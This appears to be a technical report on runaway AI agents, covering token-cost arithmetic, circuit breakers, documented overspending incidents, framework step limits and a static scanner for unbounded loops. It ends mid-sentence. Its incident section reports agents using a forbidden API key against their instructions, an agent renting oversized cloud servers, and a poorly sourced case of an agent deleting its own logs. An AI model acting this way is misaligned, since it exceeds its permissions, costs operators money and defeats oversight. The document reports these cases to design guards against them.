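# Loop detection, spending caps and circuit breakers for runaway AI agents

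## What a runaway agent is and what a circuit breaker does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it gives a final answer or something outside the loop stops it. People use agents to write software, search the web, operate business programs and buy things. A runaway agent keeps consuming resources without making progress, or consumes far more than its task warrants. It may repeat one action for hours, start dozens of other agents, or spend money nobody meant it to spend. Often no error message appears, because each action works as designed.

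Engineers mostly use two kinds of guard against runaway agents. A ceiling is a fixed maximum on steps, time, tokens or money, regardless of what the agent does. A spending cap is a ceiling on money that blocks further calls, whereas an alert only reports them. A circuit breaker blocks further calls when a particular rule, its trip condition, is met, and allows a trial before normal running resumes. Both guards risk a false halt, which is stopping a run that would have succeeded at acceptable cost. Long runs are now ordinary. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, the model can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents (further agents that the first one starts). Length alone is therefore a poor sign of trouble, as is a large number of agents.

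### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a typical agent, works. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments, such as the tool "shell" with a command that prints a file. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result, the observation, to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. Each pass through this loop is a step, and the full sequence of steps is a run.

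In the basic agent loop, the run ends only when the model answers without calling a tool. The blog post *expensively quadratic*, from exe.dev, the company that makes the coding agent Shelley, shows this as a "while True" loop in ten lines of Python. Nothing in the code counts the steps or compares one with another.

### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

Providers charge by the token, the word fragment models use to read and write text. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. An agent's input can still cost more in total than its output, because the harness resends the history at every step, while the model produces each output token only once.

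Suppose the first prompt has s tokens and each step adds d tokens, counting the tool call and its observation together. Step 1 reads s tokens, step 2 reads s + d, and step k reads s + (k−1)d. Over n steps the first term adds up to n·s. The second is d times the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to n−1, which is n(n−1)/2. The run therefore reads

n·s + d·n(n−1)/2 tokens.

If an agent starts with s = 5,000 tokens of context, adds d = 1,000 per step and rereads the whole context each time, a run of 100 steps reads 500,000 + 4,950,000 = 5.45 million tokens. A run of 200 steps reads 20.9 million, nearly four times as many. An agent that loops through the second hundred steps therefore wastes about three times as many tokens as it read in the first hundred.

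In practice prompt caching lowers these sums a great deal. The provider stores its processed form of the prompt's beginning, and if the next prompt starts with exactly the same text, it charges a reduced rate for that part. For Fable 5.2 a cache read costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Storing new text costs more than plain input: Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists $10 per million tokens for an entry that lasts five minutes and $16 for one that lasts an hour. At the five-minute rate, and leaving output aside, the worked example comes to this:

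| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of cache reads in the cached cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.45 million | $43.60 | $2.11 | 51% |
| 200 | 20.9 million | $167.20 | $6.18 | 67% |
| 500 | 127.25 million | $1,018.00 | $30.39 | 83% |

If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 new tokens in each step, output adds $0.80 per hundred steps.

Bolin writes that cache hits make running the model linear rather than quadratic in the length of the conversation. This applies to the provider's computation, but the customer's bill still has a quadratic term, because the customer is charged for every cached token at every step, though at a lower rate. In a coding session that cost exe.dev $12.93, cache reads made up half the cost by the time the prompt had reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. A cached token then cost a tenth as much as a fresh one. Anthropic has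 since cut its cache-read price by 75%, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September. Cache reads therefore reach half the cost later in a session, but they still reach it if the session is long enough.

Measured costs fit the arithmetic. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer for 28 days and found that 99.3% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut the cost by 88.6%. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found that cache reads made up 58% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own agent kit, cache writes 17% and output 25%. *Watch out for cache read costs* prices a hypothetical session on Claude Opus 5 at $2.32 for 20 steps and $21.34 for 100, about nine times as much for five times the steps. On OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the same session went from $2.16 to $36.20.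 The cost rose faster there because OpenAI adds a surcharge for long prompts. It still applied that surcharge to a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, whose price list doubles input and cache rates once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The worked example would pass that threshold at step 269.

A runaway agent can also lose the savings from caching. The cache requires an exact match from the first token onward, so changing the model or the tool list mid-run forces the provider to process everything again. Cache entries also expire. With a 100,000-token prompt on Fable 5.2, reading the history from the cache costs $0.02 per step, while writing it again costs $1.00. An agent that checks on something every ten minutes, with cache entries that last five minutes, incurs the higher cost each time, so even a slow loop can be expensive.

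Context compression reduces the quadratic term itself by replacing older parts of the history with a summary once the history passes some threshold. If the harness in the worked example cut the prompt back to 10,000 tokens after every 50 steps, 200 steps would read 6.65 million tokens instead of 20.9 million (plus three summarising calls), and from there on the total would grow in proportion to the number of steps. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites the agent company Manus for a five- to tenfold saving from combining compression, caching and selective loading of context. Compression and caching interfere with each other, since a rewritten history no longer matches the cache. Grida's *Cost Optimization*, a set of design rules for an agent, warns that pruning in mid-session can cost more than it saves, and mostly limits it to moments when the harness compresses anyway.

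Compression also removes an accidental limit on how long an agent can run. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, and an agent without compression eventually fills it and fails. In the worked example, GPT-6 Astra, with its window of 1,050,000 tokens, would reach this limit after a little over 1,000 steps, by which point the run would already be expensive. With automatic compression, which Codex now uses, a run can go on indefinitely.

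### The software circuit breaker

The obvious place to look for a remedy is the software that already protects services from one another. When one program calls another over a network and the second hangs, callers pile up waiting for it, exhaust their own resources and fail in turn. Michael Nygard's book "Release It!" popularised a guard against such cascades, the circuit breaker, and *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, gives a version in code. (The name "circuit breakers" also belongs to an unrelated method of training models against harmful outputs.)

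The breaker sits between the caller and the service and has three states. While it is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. In the article's example, it opens after five failures in a row. While it is open, every call immediately returns an error without reaching the service. After a cool-down period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if the call succeeds and restarts the cool-down if the call fails.

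Later descriptions keep the states but refine how the breaker counts failures. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker opens when failures exceed a threshold within a given period, and the cool-down gives the faulty system time to recover. By default, the breaker in Microsoft's .NET software opens for five seconds when 10% of calls fail, provided there were at least 100 calls in the past 30 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025). The same guide recommends starting at 50%, because a low threshold shuts off healthy services during brief faults, which is the equivalent of a false halt in an agent.

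Such a breaker does not stop a looping agent whose tool calls succeed. For example, an agent might search a company's documents for "refund policy", get three paragraphs, and keep repeating the search every ten seconds. Each search returns promptly and without error, so even after a thousand calls the failure count is zero and the breaker stays closed. Occasional errors change little, because in the simple version the next success resets the count. The .NET defaults have a further gap. An agent that makes one call every ten seconds makes only three calls in the sampling window, far short of the required 100, so the breaker would not open even if every call failed, unless other traffic also passed through it.

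A time limit on single calls also misses the loop. According to the docs.rs documentation for *tool-loop-guard*, a small programming library, the repeated call produces no errors for a circuit breaker to count, and each call finishes too quickly to reach a time limit.

Much of the classic circuit breaker is still useful for agents. An agent's tools sometimes go down, and a classic breaker with thresholds set for low traffic can stop calls to them. The .NET version also lets the engineer define what counts as a failure, which doesn't have to be an error code. It could be "the third identical search with an identical result". The engineer has to find a trip condition that stops runaway agents without stopping healthy long runs.

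### Five forms of runaway

Which condition works for a circuit breaker depends on how the agent runs away. Some definitions cover only one way. *What Is a Runaway Agent?*, a glossary entry from the software vendor JumpCloud, reserves the term for a process stuck in a recursive loop. At least five forms of runaway behavior can run up a bill, and they leave different traces in the record of tool calls.

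The simplest kind of loop is the same call repeated. A tool call is an exact repeat if it has the same arguments as an earlier one and returns the same observation, so the agent has learned nothing from it. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* describes repeated actions without effect as the dominant failure in tools that operate computers through the screen, and adds that the model usually cannot see its own loop. The guard also checks for a screen that never changes, which catches an agent clicking in different places in a frozen window. The test has to compare observations as well as calls, because an agent that asks a server every minute whether a job has finished has a good reason to make identical calls, and at some point the answer changes.

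An agent can also alternate between two actions. For example, it changes a setting, sees one test fail, changes it back, sees another test fail, and starts over. A guard that compares only neighbouring calls misses this loop because no call matches the one just before it. Two agents can also form a loop, such as a writer and a reviewer who keep returning the same draft. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* describes pairs in which neither agent malfunctions and each follows its instructions precisely. PolicyLayer, which sells protection against such loops, says they frequently run for days before anyone detects them.

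An agent that makes no progress is harder to recognise when its actions vary. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. All eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and none solved another 100. Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens per task on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. The researchers think this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a task they cannot solve, so they keep exploring, retrying and re-reading. The models date from 2025 and differ widely, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a newer model would waste. Such waste would still be hard to detect in a newer model, because successful runs also involve reading files and trying fixes. An unusually high bill is not proof of a runaway agent either.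 When the same model repeated the same task, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token counts differed thirtyfold.

A runaway agent can also start other agents uncontrollably. Pillar Security's *Runaway Agent / Reasoning Loop DoS*, an entry in a vendor's list of risks, describes a misconfigured chain in which subagents start subagents until the account's quota is gone. An attacker can cause this deliberately, and MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, part of a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes such self-delegation loops. Usage grows much faster than in a single run. If every agent starts three others, there are 1,093 agents by the sixth generation after the first. Each may take only a few steps, so a limit of 100 steps per agent would not stop any of them, and it would allow 109,300 steps in total.

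The last form takes only a single tool call. An agent that can rent computers picks a cluster at $3,000 a day for a job that a small server could do, or enters a quantity of 1,000 where the user wanted 10. The call succeeds and the token bill is a few cents, so counting repeats or capping steps or tokens cannot catch the mistake. The harness has to check the amount before it executes the call, because the agent has already placed the order by the time a result comes back.

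## Learn from the documented incidents

Some public accounts of runaway agents come from the operator or from people who watched the agent. Others repeat an earlier retelling, and their numbers are sometimes inconsistent. Retellings also tend to leave out details an engineer needs to choose the right guard, such as what the agent was paying for and how anyone found out.

### The accounting agent

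A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. One record contained a corrupted null value (null marks missing data), and the formatting tool the agent called to handle it failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction, and each attempt triggered more paid calls. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live business transactions.

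*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) tells the story this way and credits it to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same report for the trade site Help Net Security. Mandiant investigates incidents for its clients, so it was probably close to the event, but the affected company is anonymous and outsiders cannot check the figures. Churchill blames the lack of a ceiling. That is a reasonable guess given the size of the bill, but Churchill relies on published reports and doesn't describe the company's guards or how it noticed the loop.

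The agent probably worked on several branches in parallel or triggered a batch of calls at each step, though neither detail is in the story. At 15,000 calls an hour, a new call starts every 0.24 seconds on average. A simple agent loop makes one call at a time, and a large model rarely answers that fast. If each call took five seconds, about 21 calls would have been running at any moment.

The average cost per call, about $3.33, is also high. At Fable 5.2's input price, that buys roughly 416,000 uncached input tokens. Either the agent re-sent an enormous history without caching, or some of the money went to other paid services. In the second case, a token cap would have missed much of the spending, and only a cap on money or calls would have covered it.

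Several guards could have helped. Unlike the repeated search for "refund policy", this loop began with a real error, so a classic circuit breaker on the formatting tool might have opened after a few failures. The run might still have continued, because the agent could have looked for another way to fix the record. A ceiling of 200 calls, Churchill's illustrative number, would have ended the run after 48 seconds and about $667. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask a human when it meets an error it cannot resolve. If the company had let the agent propose corrections but not apply them, the loop would still have cost money, but it could not have changed the live transactions.

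### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobby network in which volunteers practise using the technology that connects the internet's large networks. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how, on 9 May 2026, an account that introduced itself as a friendly AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, because its user wanted an index of the network. The agent wrote that its instructions barred it from writing code in git repositories, where DN42 keeps its registry. It also had a deadline, because its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, would expire the following week. DN42 told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

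The instructions did not stop the agent from renting computers. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided that it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent then repeatedly reapplied its template, a file that lists everything to set up, creating more copies of the whole installation. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

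Lan Tian saw the agent's behaviour first-hand in DN42's public channels, but presumably learned the size of the bill from the operator's messages. One member had suspected a scam from the start. Bystanders may also have caused part of the bill. Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (customers pay for egress traffic, which is data that leaves AWS), so some of them apparently tried to make the agent spend more. This is a risk for any agent that talks to strangers.

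The key's expiry date set only a very loose time limit. A full week at $6,531 a day would have cost about $45,700. A budget alert would also have been slow, because AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by 24 hours. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant cited by InfoQ, recommends a rule that prevents an account from starting expensive types of machine. Such a rule would have blocked the agent's first order and made the repetition nearly harmless, since a hundred copies of a $5 server cost less than $1 an hour.

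AWS's activity log records the start of a machine within minutes, so an alert on that log could also have reached the operator long before the bill. A test for exact repeats might have failed, because each new copy normally gets a new machine identifier, which would have made the observations differ. For this kind of spending, the guard could instead count how often the agent makes the same request, regardless of the response.

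Halting the agent would not have stopped the bill, because rented machines cost money until someone shuts them down. According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and decided that only people may take part.

### Overspending without a loop

The software company Improvado reported that its own agents spent $1,768 in one night. When they ran into an obstacle, the agents found a working key in their local environment and used it, although their prompt told them not to. No alert fired. This case is better sourced than most larger ones because the company is giving a first-hand account of its own mistake.

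A cap on the key that the agents were supposed to use would have changed nothing, because they spent the money through the forbidden one. There is no sign that the agents repeated themselves, so a loop detector would have found little. As Improvado concluded, the instruction in the prompt was only a request. A guard had to cover every key the agents could reach, either by capping each one or by keeping the forbidden key out of their environment.

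A much larger overrun happened at Amazon, which spent $1.8 million on a failed Claude job. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the job exceeded its budget by 860%, which puts the budget at about $187,500. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the spending went unnoticed for nearly five months. It is unclear whether an agent looped or did a lot of unsuccessful work. Either way, Amazon had estimated the job's cost, but the estimate did not stop the spending. A cap at twice the budget would have saved about $1.4 million.

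Fortune (2026) reports a smaller unexpected bill, of about $1,000, which a chief executive named Jenkins ran up in one weekend with an agent that he described as "cooking away". He found the sum annoying for a weekend but not especially large. The agent may well have been doing useful work. Whether it was a runaway depends on what the result was worth, which can't be determined from the bill alone.

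### Two stories with weak sourcing

In one of the most widely repeated stories about runaway agents, two agents in a four-agent system sent each other requests until they had spent $47,000. Retellings usually go back to a post by Teja Kusireddy. In RapidFlow Automation's version, *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, an agent called the Analyzer asks another, the Verifier, for clarification. The Verifier replies with more instructions, the Analyzer expands its work and asks for confirmation, and the Verifier requests changes. This cycle continues for 11 days. The team has a dashboard that would have shown the rising cost, but assumes the extra spending comes from new users.

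The weekly spending that RapidFlow Automation lists doesn't match a bill of $47,000 over 11 days. The figures of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 cover four weeks and add up to $25,658. If the spending continued at the fourth week's rate, it would have taken about eight more days to spend the remaining $21,342. In that case, the team's spending lasted about five weeks, and the 11 days can account for only part of the bill.

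The growth is also too fast for a single loop. If two agents exchange messages at a steady pace and each message resends the history, the total cost grows roughly with the square of the running time. The weekly costs over four weeks would then be in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Caching, compression or a long fixed prompt would not make the growth any steeper. In the retelling, the ratio is 1 to 7 to 49 to 145, so something else must have increased, perhaps the number of loops running at once. If more users were starting more loops, the team's explanation was partly right.

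The loop may still have happened. Spending $47,000 in 11 days works out to $178 an hour, and two agents could spend that at Fable 5.2's prices if they re-sent 200,000 tokens of uncached history every 32 seconds. But the story isn't reliable enough to establish a precise burn rate. If it is broadly true, a test for exact repeats would probably have missed the loop, because the Analyzer's text kept growing. A limit on the number of exchanges between the two agents would have caught it, and so would a spending cap. Going by the weekly figures, a $500 cap would have stopped the loop on about the tenth day.

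The other story comes from *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), which reports that an OpenAI Codex agent started 826 child tasks from one prompt on 10 July 2026, used an estimated $78,000 in tokens (about $94 per child task) and deleted most of its own logs. The original report has not been traced, and if most of the logs are gone, the number of tasks and their cost would be hard to reconstruct. The case would be a striking example of agents starting other agents, but it is too uncertain to base a limit on, so the comparison below leaves it out.

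### Burn rates and time to react

The burn rate, or cost per hour, determines whether a person can step in at all. The table's figures are based on even spending over each run, except in the row with weekly figures. They use eight hours for Improvado's night and five months for Amazon's $1.8 million, which makes Amazon's pace only a rough guess. The last column shows how long a person would have had, from the start of the run, to keep the loss below $1,000.

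| Incident | Duration | Cost | Cost per hour | Cost per call | Time until $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | under 1 hour | about $50,000 | over $50,000 | about $3.33 | about 72 seconds |
| Amazon's failed job | nearly 5 months | $1.8 million | about $500 | unknown | about 2 hours |
| DN42 scan | about 1 day | $6,531 | $272 | machines billed by time | 3.7 hours |
| Improvado's agents | one night | $1,768 | about $221 | unknown | about 4.5 hours |
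| $47,000 loop, as an 11-day run | 11 days | $47,000 | $178 | unknown | 5.6 hours |
| $47,000 loop, by weekly figures | 4 weeks | $25,658 | $38 | unknown | about 14 days |
| Jenkins's weekend | 2 days | about $1,000 | $21 | unknown | 2 days |

In every case except the accounting agent's, a person who knew what was happening would have had hours to stop it. The operators didn't know. If they depend on an alert, they lose roughly

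hourly rate × (reporting delay + reaction time)

after the spending passes the alert's threshold. For the DN42 scan, a billing delay of 24 hours is enough to explain the whole $6,531. If an alert from the activity log had taken five minutes to arrive and the operator had needed another half hour to shut everything down, the loss would have been about $160. With the same delays, the accounting agent would still have spent about $29,000. At that speed the harness has to check the limit before each call, because no person can react in time.

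Stolen access keys offer another comparison, since thieves have every reason to spend fast. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was usually $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its keys, used them to run Claude models, and ran up a $14,000 charge in a single day, or $583 an hour. That is about twice the rate of the DN42 scan, but a small fraction of the accounting agent's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the losses from such thefts at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A cap attached to the key limits the damage from both thieves and runaway agents, whereas a loop detector in the harness does nothing against thieves because they never use the harness.

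A trip condition based on the table, such as stopping any agent that spends more than $100 an hour, could stop healthy runs. The cached 200-step run in the worked example cost $7.78 including output, or about $14 an hour if a step takes ten seconds. A hundred subagents working at that pace spend $1,400 an hour, more than any case in the table except the accounting agent.

A better comparison is between what a run cost and what the task should have cost. The DN42 scan cost about 1,300 times the estimate of $5, and Amazon's job cost 9.6 times its budget. Token use varies even when the same model repeats the same task, by up to thirtyfold in the study by Bai and colleagues. A limit of 100 times the expected cost would leave plenty of room for that variation and would have stopped the DN42 scan at $500, but it would have let Amazon's job finish. A limit of five times would have stopped both,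 but it might also stop legitimate runs of tasks that vary a lot. Either limit requires someone to estimate the cost before the run, which the DN42 operator apparently left to the agent.

### How often agents run away

The number of runaway agents can't be estimated from these cases because nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. Six published cases would imply 60 incidents in total if one in ten becomes public, or 60,000 if one in ten thousand does. The share also varies with the size of the bill. An operator may never notice a run that wastes $40, because it looks like a slightly expensive day. Even the $1,000 weekend became public only because a chief executive was willing to talk about it.

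Published incidents also give a skewed picture of how limits perform. Nobody writes an article about a limit that stopped a loop at $20. If a limit stops a useful run an hour before it would have finished, the operator probably raises the limit and starts again, and that isn't reported either. A team that set its limits from published incidents alone would see many that were too loose and hardly any that were too tight. To find out how often its own agents run away, and how often its guards stop healthy work, the team has to keep records of all its runs, including the inexpensive, uneventful ones.

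## Find loops without an effective bound before deployment

Engineers can find some runaway loops in an agent's code before deployment. If the result of one step can send the agent back to an earlier step, and nothing limits how often this happens, the agent may never stop. A good place to start looking is the framework, the library that supplies the agent loop so that developers only have to add tools and instructions.

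### The limits that frameworks offer

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, limits the number of turns in a run with a setting called max_turns. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call plus any resulting tool calls, so a turn is roughly a step. When a run exceeds the limit, the library raises an error or, as OpenAI's *Running agents* explains, returns an answer the developer has prepared. Tessl, which documents software packages, gives a default of 10 turns for version 0.6.0. That is enough for a question and a few searches but not for a long programming task. If the library only raises an error, the operator can also lose finished work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user on OpenAI's forum could not retrieve the last tool result after the error.

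LangGraph, a library from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes do work such as calling the model or running tools, and whose edges determine which node runs next. Its recursion_limit setting caps the number of scheduler rounds, which can differ a lot from the number of calls. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. Pawel Twardziak replied that tool calls requested together share one round, so the run took only about 33 to 35 rounds.

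Twardziak also gave a formula. Let L be the limit, a the number of extra functions that run once per run as their own nodes, and h the number that run before or after every model call. The largest number of model calls is then

N = (L − a) / (h + 2), rounded down.

With a limit of 25, the agent gets 12 model calls if there are no extra functions and 8 if one function runs before each call. Adding a loop detector as that function would shorten the longest possible run by a third, even if it never detects a loop.

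LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the default limit as 25. An engineer who sets another value should check that it takes effect in deployment. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set a limit of 100 that worked locally, but the deployed agent was still falsely halted at 25. If a deployment drops a limit lower than the default, the agent runs longer than intended.

LangGraph raises an error when a run reaches the recursion limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says the cause is often an infinite loop, such as two nodes that lead to each other with no exit, but that a complex graph can also reach the default limit in normal use. For complex graphs, it suggests a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example. krishnaik.in's *When a loop will not stop*, a lesson for LangGraph 1.2, says that raising the limit is almost never the fix. This is true for a cycle with no exit, where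 a higher limit only makes the same failure more expensive.

LangChain's older agent loop, AgentExecutor, has a max_iterations limit. When it reaches the limit, it returns a message instead of raising an error, according to the software vendor Future AGI. The newer create_agent function repeats until the model requests no more tools. Developers can add separate limits on model calls and tool calls, per run or per conversation. A reply to Jewells in *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls* lists three options for when the tool limit is reached: return an error message to the model and let it continue, raise an error, or end the run cleanly. The first is the default, so adding the tool limit without changing its settings does not necessarily limit the run.

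*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits in two other frameworks. CrewAI has an iteration cap called max_iter. AutoGen, in which several agents talk to each other, can end a conversation after a fixed number of turns or when a message passes a termination test. The termination test alone does not limit the conversation's length, because it depends on a model writing the right message.

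### A loop hidden inside a model call

A limit helps only if it counts the right loop. Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or actions that enlarge the stored history, without an effective limit. A feedback path is a route by which the output of one action leads back to another. The definition concerns what the code permits, so it can apply to an agent even if most of its runs end normally because the model eventually stops calling tools.

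Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. It contains a wrapper, a piece of code that makes a provider's model look like any other model to the rest of the program. For models from the company Moonshot, the wrapper works like this:

1. It sends the message history to the model.
2. It reads the finish reason, a label in the response that shows why the model stopped writing.
3. If the model requested a web search, the wrapper appends the request and a tool message to the history.
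4. If the finish reason is "tool_calls", it goes back to the first step. Otherwise it returns the response.

Only the model's output can end the loop. The wrapper has no limit on calls or time, and its "break" statement only exits the inner loop that goes through the requested tools. If the first tool in the list is not the web search, the wrapper appends nothing and sends the model the same history again.

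A step limit in the surrounding framework would not help much, because the framework counts the whole loop as one model call, however many times the wrapper contacts the provider.

### How the scanner checks a limit

Hou and colleagues built the tool IAL-Scan, which looks for such loops by analysing source code without running it. It first translates the code into a common representation that locates the loops and lists the costly calls, the actions that lengthen the history, and any limits and exits. This requires a model of each framework. In LangGraph, for example, an edge can make a node run even though no code calls that node directly. In other frameworks, a developer registers a tool in one file and a dispatcher calls it from another.

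The tool uses these facts to build an "agentic loop dependence graph". Its nodes are loop controls, costly calls, growing histories and the functions or workflows that contain them. Its edges show how execution moves between them. In the bisheng graph, one edge leads from the loop control to the model call, and another leads back for the next pass.

The tool then ignores the exits and searches the graph for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. Each group is a possible loop, as is a single node with an edge to itself. The tool keeps a loop only if an agent can reach it and it does something costly or makes the history grow, so it drops ordinary cycles such as code that fetches a long list page by page.

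For each remaining loop, IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether the loop continues, which could be a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program. It then checks whether a limit covers the repeated path. Suppose an evaluator rejects an agent's answer and starts the agent again. A cap of 25 turns on the agent limits each attempt but not the number of attempts, so the outer loop is still unbounded. The tool accepts framework defaults, limits from configuration files and limits that it can verify. It rejects limits that are missing, weak, disabled or outside the repeated path. An accepted limit may still be set to the wrong number for the task.

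Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 by default) reviews an extract of the code around each candidate. The model can only remove candidates, and the tool accepts a removal only if the extract supports it and the earlier analysis does not contradict it.

### Results on 6,549 projects

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public agent projects written in Python, with 33 million lines of code. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers read the code behind each finding and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. Because they only read the code, the study doesn't show how often any of these loops runs away. In the six false alarms, the loop was real but had a limit, such as a counter outside the loop body or a framework default.

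| Failure pattern | What sends the agent back | Findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | a parser or validator rejects the output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | the model requests another tool | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat | agents keep answering each other | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop | an edge leads to an earlier node | 9 | 8 |
| Message re-entry | a message triggers the agent again | 7 | 2 |
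| Runner, delegation or evaluator | another component restarts the agent | 5 | 4 |

Unbounded retries are easy to write by accident. LiteRAG, for example, asks a model for a plan until it gets one it can parse and accept. The code suppresses parsing errors and resets its success flag whenever it rejects a plan, so the loop never ends if the model keeps writing malformed plans. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar problem with empty responses. It appends the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, which also makes the next call longer.

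The NVIDIA loop is inside a single function. If that function is a node in a LangGraph agent, the scheduler counts everything inside it as one round, so the recursion limit doesn't stop the loop, for the same reason that a step limit doesn't stop the bisheng wrapper. This may explain some of the 23 findings in LangGraph projects, even though LangGraph has a default recursion limit. AutoGen projects had 22 findings. Together, the two frameworks account for two thirds of the findings, but that may only reflect how many projects use them.

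Hou and colleagues list the lack of a strong limit as a root cause of all 68 failures, but this follows from their definition, since they only confirmed loops without one. The other causes are more informative, though they overlap. Tool results drove the retries in 28 cases, the model's own output determined when to stop in 26, and the loop had no exit at all in 23.

### Which parts of the scanner matter

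To see what each part contributes, the researchers switched off one at a time and repeated the analysis on the 264 projects.

| Version | Candidates | Findings | Confirmed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Without framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the filter for costly agent actions | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the check that a limit covers the path | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
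| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the language model's review | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework models and the language model's review clearly prevent many false alarms. The evidence for the coverage check is surprisingly weak, given how central the check is to the method. Without it, the tool found 60 failures and raised 10 false alarms. Three runs of the full tool found 68, 64 and 60 failures, with 6, 9 and 10 false alarms. The version without the check matched the worst of these runs, so its lower score could be due to chance. The language model probably duplicates part of the check, since it is also asked to look for limits.

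The number of failures kept also depends on the reviewing model. With the same 340 candidates, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 54 of the 68 failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash 47 and GPT-5.4 mini 41. An engineer who audits one project could skip the review and read every candidate, because projects with any candidates had fewer than two on average. Without the review, the analysis takes about four seconds per project.

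A general coding agent can do part of this job. The researchers ran Codex, also with GPT-5.5, on the same 264 projects for up to three minutes each. It found 50 of the 68 failures and raised 140 alerts. Prompting the model directly with one file at a time found 23 and raised 183 alerts. IAL-Scan used about 4,200 tokens per project, compared with 141,900 for Codex.

The comparison favours IAL-Scan in several ways. The 68 failures are the ones that IAL-Scan had found, so it could not score below 100%. Codex hit the time or error limit in 75 projects, and direct prompting saw at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file. Anyone auditing their own agent can give a coding agent more time, and newer models are available. It would be reasonable to use both IAL-Scan and a coding agent, because Codex and direct prompting also found seven real failures that IAL-Scan had missed.

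Those seven bring the known failures in the 264 projects to 75, of which IAL-Scan found 91%. Its recall over the whole corpus is unknown because the researchers used no other method to search the other 6,285 projects, where it found no candidates. The 47 affected projects, 0.7% of the corpus, are therefore a minimum.

The method is also narrow by design. It covers only Python and eight frameworks, and it handles custom schedulers poorly. Its most important exclusion is lack of progress that the code does not reveal. For example, IAL-Scan would report nothing about an agent that has a working limit of 200 steps and uses them all to reread the same three files. It would also miss the DN42 agent's choice of oversized servers. A clean scan means that the tool found no loop without an effective bound, but the agent can still waste everything its limits allow.

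### Nested limits multiply

Even when every loop has a limit, the total can be surprisingly high. Suppose a supervising agent starts 10 child agents. Each child may take 25 turns, and the harness makes up to three attempts at each child's task. Together these limits allow

10 × 25 × 3 = 750 model calls,

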